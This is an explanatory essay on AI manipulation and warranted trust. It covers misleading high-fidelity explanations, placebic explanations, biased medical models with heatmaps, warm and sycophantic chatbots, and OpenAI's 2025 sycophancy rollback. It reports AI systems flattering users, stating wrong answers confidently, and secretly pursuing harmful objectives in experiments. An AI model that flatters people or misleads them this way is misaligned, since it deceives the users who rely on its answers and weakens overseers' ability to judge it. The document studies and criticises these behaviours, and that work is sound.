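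Some philosophers think no definition can settle all of these cases. The Stanford entry describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that an influence is more clearly manipulative the more it has features such as exploiting weaknesses and being hard to see. On that view, the deliberately misleading explanation would be a clear case and the warm voice a less clear one. This may match how people use the word "manipulation" better than any single definition does, but it gives a designer less help in deciding whether to use the voice.

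### Manipulating someone into trust that is deserved

The hardest case for critics of manipulation is a soothing voice that raises a wary doctor's trust in good software to exactly the level the software deserves. Her patients benefit, and she is right that the software is good. Barnhill might not count this as manipulation, because on her version of the trickery account, manipulation typically or probably works against the target's interests. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford entry, would have more reason to count it, because he says that a manipulator can get people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

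Similar cases come up in the debate over *nudging*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle influences that steer people towards better choices without forcing them. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive than if she says that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who thinks the operation is best for her patient could use this. Defenders of nudging point out that she has to give the figure one way or the other, or at least give one version first. Designers could make the same argument about trust cues.

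The Stanford entry replies that nudges aren't acceptable just because influence is unavoidable. A passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, designers who can't avoid affecting trust aren't entitled to affect it however they like. The reply succeeds, but it doesn't show that a nudge towards a good operation is as bad as pushing a rival off a train, since the surgeon is trying to help the person she influences.

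Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, a view on which the surgeon's nudge and the soothing voice would need no excuse. The Stanford entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He probably did the right thing, but it would have been better if he had found another way. On this account, manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. A company that could save as many patients with measured error rates as with the soothing voice should therefore use the error rates.

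Using the voice could still be wrong even if everyone benefited. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one if it works better. This would explain why the doctor might resent the voice even after learning that her patients did well, since the company treated her as something to operate. Susser and colleagues say the deeper harm is that people lose autonomy, the ability to decide for themselves. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology really reduces autonomy. If that is right, the doctor's complaint about how the company treated her is easier to defend than a claim that it took away her ability to choose.

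The surgeon's wording affects one decision about an operation, but the voice will affect how much the doctor trusts every later reading, including those that follow a bad update. Trust that depends on the voice therefore fails the earlier test for warranted trust.

The earlier worked example gives some idea of how much this matters. There, a campaign to raise trust gained 2.6 right answers per hundred cases with the better software and lost 6.8 with the worse. Suppose that the voice has the same effect, and let *p* be the chance that the doctor has the better software. On average the voice does good only if

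2.6*p* > 6.8(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above about 72 per cent. A company that has tested its software at her hospital might be that sure, but a company that is going by its own sales demonstration has no right to be. And a company with good test results could simply show them to her.

Manipulating people into trusting a system that deserves it is usually hardest to justify when the system most clearly deserves trust, because that is when there is the most evidence to show them instead. But evidence doesn't always work. If doctors had seen the results and still rejected advice that would have saved lives, using the voice might be justified. The hospital would then have to monitor the software especially closely, because it could no longer count on the doctors to become suspicious.

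### Whether disclosure or consent cures it

The company could put a notice on the screen: "We gave this assistant a warm voice because people trust it more." On the hidden-influence account, the notice ends the manipulation if the doctor reads and understands it. Susser and colleagues reason that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. Zaire's case suggests that people can't always do this, because she understands the advertisements perfectly and they still affect her.

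In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) examined how much it helps people to know when a chatbot is manipulating them. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative messages, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. On average, the beliefs of people with the interface moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of those without it.

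This result gives only limited support to notices like the company's. In the experiment, an interface built to protect people warned them about particular messages during the conversation. A company's notice about its own product would probably be vaguer, and people might see it only once. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of the interface and found that they rarely used a side panel listing every tactic and incentive. They paid more attention to short labels under the messages. One interviewee had had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

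Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who learned of an adviser's bias gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A company might also admit to using a warm voice because candour makes people trust it more. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) raises a related concern about disclosing how algorithms work. Franke replied that such manipulation isn't automatically good or bad, since people can have good reasons to judge it differently. *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023) agrees with some of his observations but argues that his case rests on misconceptions.

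Annette Baier proposed that a trust relationship is immoral if people would stop trusting someone once they learned what that person does with their trust. *Trust as a Test for Unethical Persuasive Design* (Brennan, 2021) applies this test to products that use psychology to form habits, such as social media and slot machines. Brennan doesn't think all such products are bad. A smoker who wants to quit may choose an app partly because its designers used these methods.

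The measured error rates pass the test easily. If the doctor learned how the company had produced them, she would have more reason to trust the software where it does well. The misleading explanation fails, because she would stop relying on it as soon as she heard about the scanner. It is harder to predict whether the small adjustments would pass. A doctor who learned that the company added the control to increase use might keep using the software, since she also knows how accurate it is, or she might feel foolish and stop. Researchers could find out by telling half of a group of users why the control was there.

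The warm voice exposes a weakness in the test. The doctor might learn everything about how the voice works and still trust the software just as much, because voices affect people whether or not they know it. Zaire's doubts also survive her knowledge, which is what makes her case disturbing. So a better test is whether the user, knowing how the influence works, would *want* it to affect her. The smoker would say yes, but Zaire would presumably say no, and so might the doctor if she thought about her patients.

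The answer isn't always a reliable guide. The doctor might approve of the voice because it makes her day more pleasant, even though the patient bears most of the risk if it makes the doctor careless. The smoker's case is simpler because she agreed to the influence beforehand for a purpose of her own, and would bear most of the harm if it went wrong.

Someone who picks a warm voice from a menu has consented to the voice, but not necessarily to believing its medical advice more readily. A company also shouldn't use the voice to win people's trust and then ask for their consent in the same voice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly think manipulation makes consent invalid. The consent is more likely to be valid if the company asks for it in plain text before users hear the assistant speak.

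### Systems that learn to seem trustworthy

A chatbot can acquire a manner that raises trust without anyone having chosen it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval, and the chatbot can answer in either of two styles. In a cautious style, it gets 80 of every 100 answers right, and users approve of 60. In a confident style, it gets only 70 right, but users approve of 75, because they can't check most of the answers and like to hear them stated firmly. The training will favour the confident style, and users will probably trust the chatbot more even though it makes ten more mistakes per hundred answers.

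The numbers are invented, but the worry is plausible. Smith and colleagues report that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They also cite studies in which researchers told language models to be persuasive without specifying tactics, and the models used flattery and false authority.

The hidden-influence and trickery accounts both seem to require someone who intends to manipulate. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Radim Belohrad argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions, and it is unclear whether the confident chatbot has any intentions to be deceptive about. The developer does have intentions, but it may honestly have intended to make a helpful product. One could conclude that no manipulation has occurred, even if the chatbot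 misleads many people.

Many would find that conclusion hard to accept, and everyday cases give some support to a looser definition of manipulation. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems fair to call this manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. But Joan does have motives, even if they are hidden from her, so her case doesn't show that something without motives can manipulate. Some philosophers say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely like manipulation.

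The indifference view handles the chatbot more easily, because it lets us ask what explains the choice of style. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, from the same series as Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks for manipulation within *non-accidental* influence, a category that can include recommender systems and generative AI. The chatbot's confident manner is non-accidental because training selected it for users' approval, whether or not it gave them reason to believe the answers.

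But training on approval will also select the chatbot's good habits, such as clear sentences and links to sources, if users approve of them. These habits help people judge an answer, yet on a strict reading of the indifference view they would be as manipulative as the false confidence, since approval explains both. The error-rate panel raised the same difficulty. It seems more sensible to look at how people decide what to approve. If the developer had checked every answer and rewarded only the correct ones, the cautious style would have won by 80 to 70 in the example.

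A developer can therefore reduce the problem without settling whether machines have intentions. It can have people check answers before rating them, and test whether users trust the trained model more than its accuracy justifies. The Stanford entry mentions that an algorithm's manipulativeness might be traced to designers who took too little care to prevent it. That seems right for a developer who had every reason to expect false confidence and never checked for it. A developer who found it in testing and released the chatbot anyway, because people kept coming back, would be reckless in Baron's sense, and the company would then have the intention that the chatbot may lack.

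### Helpful reliance and manipulated reliance

Each account of manipulation gives the doctor a different question to ask about her own reliance on the software. If manipulation is hidden influence, she should ask whether she could easily find out what is making her rely on it. If it is trickery, she should ask whether her beliefs about the software are true and her feelings about it fit the facts. If it is pressure, she should ask whether she could ignore the advice without unpleasantness. On the indifference view, she should ask whether the company chose the screen because it shows her when the software is right. She can't tell this from the screen, and may need an auditor or a regulator to find out. Regulators use legal definitions of manipulation, which may not match any of these accounts.

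On all four accounts, a company that shows doctors honest error rates to help them judge is not manipulating them. A company that knowingly gives them a misleading explanation is manipulating them on every account except the one based on pressure, which most of its defenders don't offer as a complete definition. None of the accounts depends on how much trust increases, so honest error rates might double the use of good software without manipulating anyone.

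High trust alone therefore doesn't show that users have been manipulated. The writer Sarah Skwire similarly complained that two economists were too quick to suspect manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the economists considered irrational. Someone who relies on a chatbot more than a philosopher would may have been swayed by its voice, or she may be unable to afford another adviser.

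## Whether explanations inform users or only persuade them

Explaining a system's outputs is probably the most respected way to raise trust in it. Unlike a warm voice, an explanation seems to give a doctor a reason to believe the system's reading and lets her judge that reason. If explanations raised trust in good readings and lowered it in bad ones, few people could object to them.

It isn't certain that explanations raise trust. Peters and Visser cite a summary of experiments in which explanations sometimes raised trust, sometimes had no effect and sometimes lowered it. They add that a fall in trust may be a success, because an explanation can reveal a fault the user would have missed.

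### Explanations that match the model and still mislead

Many models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. One common solution is to explain such a model with a simpler one, such as a short list of if-then rules, that makes nearly the same predictions. Researchers call the level of agreement between the two *fidelity*. For a model *B* and an explanation *E*, it is

fidelity = 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*),

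where *L* is, in the simplest version, the share of cases in which *E* and *B* give different answers. If they differ in 2 cases out of 100, fidelity is 98 per cent.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, gave an early warning that an explanation can have high fidelity and still hide how a model works. Suppose a court's software labels every man risky and every woman safe. Of 1,000 defendants, half are men, and 490 of the men and 10 of the women have a motorcycle licence. The rule "risky if the defendant has a motorcycle licence" agrees with the software on 980 of them, a fidelity of 98 per cent, without mentioning sex. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can even have perfect fidelity when two features always go together, since a rule about one then makes the same predictions as a rule about the other.

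The researchers tested the effect on trust with bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether someone who has been arrested may go home until the trial. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts a model should use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that did the reverse, along with three explanations of it.

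In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
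| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as students who saw how it really worked. The researchers had warned all of them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The ratio of 9.8 is imprecise because only about ten students saw each version. The 9.1 per cent probably represents a single student, and if one more had trusted the classifier, the ratio would have halved. But the gap between roughly 10 per cent and 70 or 88 per cent is hard to dismiss. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the participants domain experts, which seems generous for students, and experienced judges might have been more suspicious.

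The students may also have been looking for the wrong thing. The third explanation's rules matched the classifier's decisions for about 98% of defendants, so a court that used them instead would have treated almost everyone the same way. If the classifier was unfair to black defendants, those rules would have been nearly as unfair, even though they never mention race. Someone worried about discrimination would learn more from comparing how often the model wrongly labels black and white defendants risky than from reading the list of facts it appears to use.

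### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation serves transparency and is as faithful to the model as its form allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that faithfulness to serve users' trust and understanding, for instance by fitting what the reader already knows or prefers.

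Persuasive explanations in this sense needn't be dishonest. Herman gives the example of a 40-level decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions). A researcher might cut it to 10 levels so that people can follow it. The shorter tree is less accurate but much more useful to a busy doctor.

Herman worries mainly about how researchers choose between explanations. People tend to understand and trust a model better when it fits their expectations, so an explanation that matches those expectations may score well in tests even if they are wrong. Suppose a doctor thinks ragged edges are the best sign of cancer, but her software relies mainly on which scanner took the picture. She will probably rate an explanation about ragged edges higher than one about scanners. If researchers publish the explanations that score best and others copy them, the field could gradually shift towards telling people what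 they already believe, without anyone intending to mislead them.

Herman suggests separating the two aims. A developer would first produce the most faithful explanation possible and then adapt it to its readers, so that anyone could see how much accuracy was lost in the second step. This is sensible, but it would barely have caught the misleading explanation in the bail study, which had a fidelity of 98.2 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for the one that also mentioned race and gender. Of the students, 88 per cent trusted the model after seeing the misleading explanation and 10 per cent after seeing the other, even though a loss of 0.7 percentage points would seem small in exchange for a clearer explanation. Fidelity measures how many predictions an explanation gets right, but the students cared about what those predictions were based on.

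### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation may raise trust even if it contains no information about the model. In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush. But 93 per cent agreed if she said she had to make copies, which gave them no new information.

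*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones that described the calculation and how certain the app was. A third saw *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but give no information. One was that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

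| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Each group had ten people, so the difference between no salads and four could be chance. The placebic explanations also had some content. In one, users were promised that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it is a claim about the salad that people who saw no explanations presumably never read. Some of the trust may therefore have come from the promise.

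Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers should compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. This seems right even if their result is uncertain. If a vendor shows only that doctors trust its software more when it provides explanations, the doctors may be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people saw real information that they could not understand. The participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically, but two explained themselves in words and the third displayed only unlabelled numbers. These were its estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants this.

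People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers too much, for different reasons. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and many expected the numbers to be useful later, although they couldn't have used them to find out why the robot had made a mistake. Those without one saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The study measured people's impressions of robots in videos, so it doesn't show that they would have followed a robot's advice.

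The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and hadn't expected them to increase trust. Ehsan and Riedl call this kind of unintended harm an *explainability pitfall*, as opposed to a *dark pattern*, which is a design intended to trick users. They say that a lack of bad intentions doesn't excuse designers, who should look for pitfalls before users are harmed. A pitfall can become a dark pattern without any change to the screen if a company discovers that meaningless numbers impress doctors and keeps the numbers for that reason.

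### What explanations do when the advice is wrong

Experiments that test only good advice can't show whether explanations help people recognise bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI was right, so anything that made people accept more advice would have improved their accuracy.

A similar problem affects experiments in which the AI is much better than the people using it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people looked for fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In such a study, an explanation can look useful simply because it gets people to agree with the AI more often.

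Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted parts of a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw its explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human had written them. Explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

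Average accuracy can hide this. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8. If an explanation raised people's accuracy by one percentage point on the 42 and lowered it by five points on the 8, the two effects would nearly cancel. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that explanations like these had made its doctors worse at catching the software's mistakes.

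Asking people for their opinions wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw one kind of human-written explanation said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

American regulators have hoped that professionals would do better. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works by asking 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients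 with respiratory failure from case notes and chest X-rays.

Some of the AI's predictions came from ordinary models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients a high chance of pneumonia if they were 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of each X-ray that had most influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

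| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the researchers had made these explanations obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice. On one X-ray, the heatmap coloured the bones and left out the lungs, where pneumonia occurs.

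Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations didn't help, which is slightly stronger than their data support. The heatmaps could plausibly have done anything from lowering clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by a further 2.7 percentage points to raising it by 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than if they had never seen the biased model.

One reason may be that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not why. A clinician who saw bones highlighted had to work out that bone density changes with age and that the model was using age as a stand-in for pneumonia. She also had only three cases with a biased model in which to notice the pattern. Lay people have trouble with visual explanations too. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image recognition, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations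 for wrong predictions convincing.

Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a map of the important parts of each image raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant.

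A poor explanation can also mislead people into underrating a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever accuracy they had seen. The participants were misjudging how well the classifier had done on images they had already seen. Some suspicion about how it would do on new images would be sensible, because a model that is right for strange reasons may fail on them.

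### Explanations that a chatbot writes

A heatmap at least comes from a calculation about the model, whereas a chatbot writes its explanations much as it writes everything else and can fluently defend a wrong answer. Peters and Visser note that language models write convincing, coherent text but sometimes invent facts, including entire quotations and references.

The recent studies described earlier fit the older pattern. In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In the 2026 experiment, written explanations didn't help people correct an AI's mistakes. People may still learn from a chatbot's explanation, but they often seem to take it as a reason to agree.

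Longer explanations could make mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a wrong answer depends on one false claim, and the user has time to check two claims chosen at random. If the explanation contains four claims, she has a one-in-two chance of checking the false one. If it contains ten, her chance falls to one in five, although the longer explanation probably looks more thorough. A chatbot that gave two claims and a source for each might persuade fewer people, but those who checked would be more likely to find the mistake.

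### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations did help in one part of the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the words behind its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent compared with showing its confidence alone. The researchers suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves, and learned to rely on the AI less after several obvious ones. This fits what Kim and colleagues found about inconsistencies that people could spot. An explanation seems most useful to someone who knows enough to see what is wrong with it, but a doctor most needs help with the scans she can't judge herself.

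Explanations can also include the case against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Perhaps this is because a reader who doubts that a review is positive still has to decide whether it is negative, and the highlighting may not have helped with that.

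Users may do better if they can ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different explanations of the bail classifier, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The sample is tiny, and the students had an advantage because the researchers had already asked them which facts a model shouldn't use. Without such a prompt, a doctor is less likely to ask whether her software's output depends on which scanner was used.

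Users can learn most by asking what would change a system's answer. Ehsan and Riedl recommend prompting users with what-if scenarios, and Lakkaraju and Bastani hope that explanations based on causes will be harder to abuse. In the court example, if the sex of all 1,000 defendants were changed but their motorcycle licences stayed the same, the software would change its answer for every defendant, while the rule about licences would change none. The rule agreed with the software about 98 per cent of the real defendants, but it would agree about only 2 per cent of the altered ones. The doctor could similarly ask whether a patient's estimate would fall if the hospital's other scanner had taken the picture.

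A doctor with a hundred scans to read has no time to run this test and might not know what to ask. An engineer or auditor could run it on thousands of scans before the hospital bought the software. Jabbour also urges researchers to check models for bias before anyone uses them. Explanations may be more useful at that stage than on the doctor's screen, because an auditor looking for faults is harder to reassure and sees enough cases to notice a pattern. If the auditor found that the software relied on the scanner, the vendor could fix it, and the doctor would have a better reason to trust the software than any heatmap could give her.

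Designers can't assume that explanations will help users. Raees and Papangelis reviewed how design changes of all kinds, including explanations, affected appropriate reliance, and found that the changes helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. A vendor could test its own explanations by showing real ones to some doctors and placebic ones, which give no real information, to others. Both groups would review the same scans, including some that the software got wrong, and the vendor would count how many of those mistakes each group caught.

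## Whether warm and agreeable chatbots earn the trust they gain

A chatbot can raise trust before it has explained anything. Suppose a woman asks one whether ginger helps against cancer, and later about a quarrel with her sister. It greets her by name, remembers her worry about a scan last month, says "I completely understand", answers without hesitation and usually agrees with her. These are all trust cues, but none shows whether its answers are right.

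Warmth and agreeableness might be better reasons to trust a person than a chatbot, just as an apology means more from a colleague than from a doctor's software. A friend who remembers a woman's medical scan has paid attention to her, but a chatbot can store the fact with almost no effort. Her habits for judging people are mostly sensible, but they may mislead her about a chatbot.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. But it also cites an experiment in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

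### Friendly chatbots that give false answers

In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's conversational manner makes people believe false claims. (A different Liao wrote with Sundar about trust cues in 2022.) The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent one question from a list to either a highly conversational version or a plainer one, and received a false answer. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

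The experiment also varied how people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while for the rest it was optional.

People found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the idea that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A conversational manner made people less likely to think this way, so they trusted the chatbot more.

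If that explanation is right, the plain version didn't help people reason any better, because whether a machine can detect emotions is irrelevant to whether ginger cures cancer. People who thought of the chatbot as a cold machine were more sceptical of a false answer. They might have been just as sceptical of a true one, but the experiment didn't test this because all the chatbot's answers were false.

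The results on checking are more useful to designers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an account from Liao's former university, reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the chatbot's claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, and the others did not check what the chatbot had told them about their health.

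Yazan and colleagues asked 199 participants six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

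When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high if it was warm rather than neutral. For example, if half would have agreed with the neutral chatbot, about two-thirds would have agreed with the warm one. The estimate is rough, and the true effect could be anything from a very slight increase to nearly four times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people agree more with whatever the chatbot said. This resembles the campaign to raise trust in the earlier worked example, which helped when the software was good and did harm when it was bad. The chatbot in this experiment was right half the time, and warmth had no significant effect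 on how many questions people got right.

Two features of the design may have made the effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a fairly warm one. Both chatbots also gave the same information, so the experiment would not detect any loss of accuracy caused by training a model to be friendly.

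Participants were free to check the chatbot's answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor whether it was right significantly affected whether they checked. People who reported trusting chatbots more were much less likely to check, but they answered the questions about trust after the task, which may have affected their answers.

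Whether people check an answer seems to depend largely on their own habits, so a link below it may not help the people most at risk from a mistake stated confidently. Visiting ordinary websites also didn't predict better answers. This may partly be because someone who searched could easily find the same mistake, since the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results.

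### Answers that take the user's side

Agreement is a more powerful cue than warmth because the woman can't easily find out whether the chatbot was right to agree with her. She could look up whether ginger cures cancer, but not who was right in the quarrel with her sister.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *social sycophancy*, in which a chatbot affirms a user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. A chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts what the user said but still flatters her.

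They first measured how often this happens, using 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models affirmed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. Forum users can be mistaken too, but they are unlikely to be mistaken half the time. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models may do better or worse.

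Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their own lives, and it either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how endorsement changed people's average ratings, compared with criticism.

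| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the first and third experiments, people also reported 6 to 9 per cent more trust in the endorsing AI and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13 per cent higher. They didn't seem to notice that it was only echoing them. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated the agreeable and critical replies as about equally objective. Some called the agreeable chatbot "fair" or "honest".

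The study compared the endorsing chatbot with one that disapproved, so part of the gap in trust may come from people's dislike of criticism. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took those as approval. Nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, and some people who were told they had done nothing wrong may have been told the truth. But the endorsing chatbot would have taken their side even if they had behaved badly, and they would have trusted it just as much, so that trust isn't warranted.

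The title's claim that sycophancy "promotes dependence" goes further than the evidence. After a single conversation, people said they would use the chatbot again, but patients also say they would return to a good doctor. It would take months of observation to find out whether agreeable chatbots make people less able to manage without them.

Tone mattered much less than agreement in these experiments. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on people's judgements of their own conduct, and hardly any on their trust. Liao and Sundar's participants responded more strongly to manner. Perhaps people pay attention to manner when they can't judge an answer's content, as with a medical claim, whereas someone who has just quarrelled with her sister mainly wants to know whether the chatbot agrees with her.

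Warning people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them from its influence. When participants thought a reply came from an AI instead of a person, they trusted it less and rated it lower, but the reply changed their judgements just as much. A campaign to make people distrust chatbots might therefore succeed without making them rely on chatbots any less.

### An update that users liked

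The worry about training chatbots on users' approval seems to have come true at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a public statement explaining the withdrawal, says that the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

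OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

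An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a reply's score is its quality plus *w* times the share of users who approve of it. A candid reply has a quality of 0.8 and 60 per cent of users approve. A flattering reply has a quality of 0.7 and 80 per cent approve. The candid reply wins if

0.8 + 0.6*w* > 0.7 + 0.8*w*,

which means that *w* must be below 0.5. Now suppose that *w* starts at 0.2 and that two separate changes each add 0.2. Either change alone leaves *w* at 0.4, and the candid reply still wins. Together they raise it to 0.6, and training starts to favour flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

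OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The automatic tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who liked it. It judged that trial by thumbs-up clicks, users' preferences and how much they used the model. Users' approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it may have been what pushed the model towards flattery.

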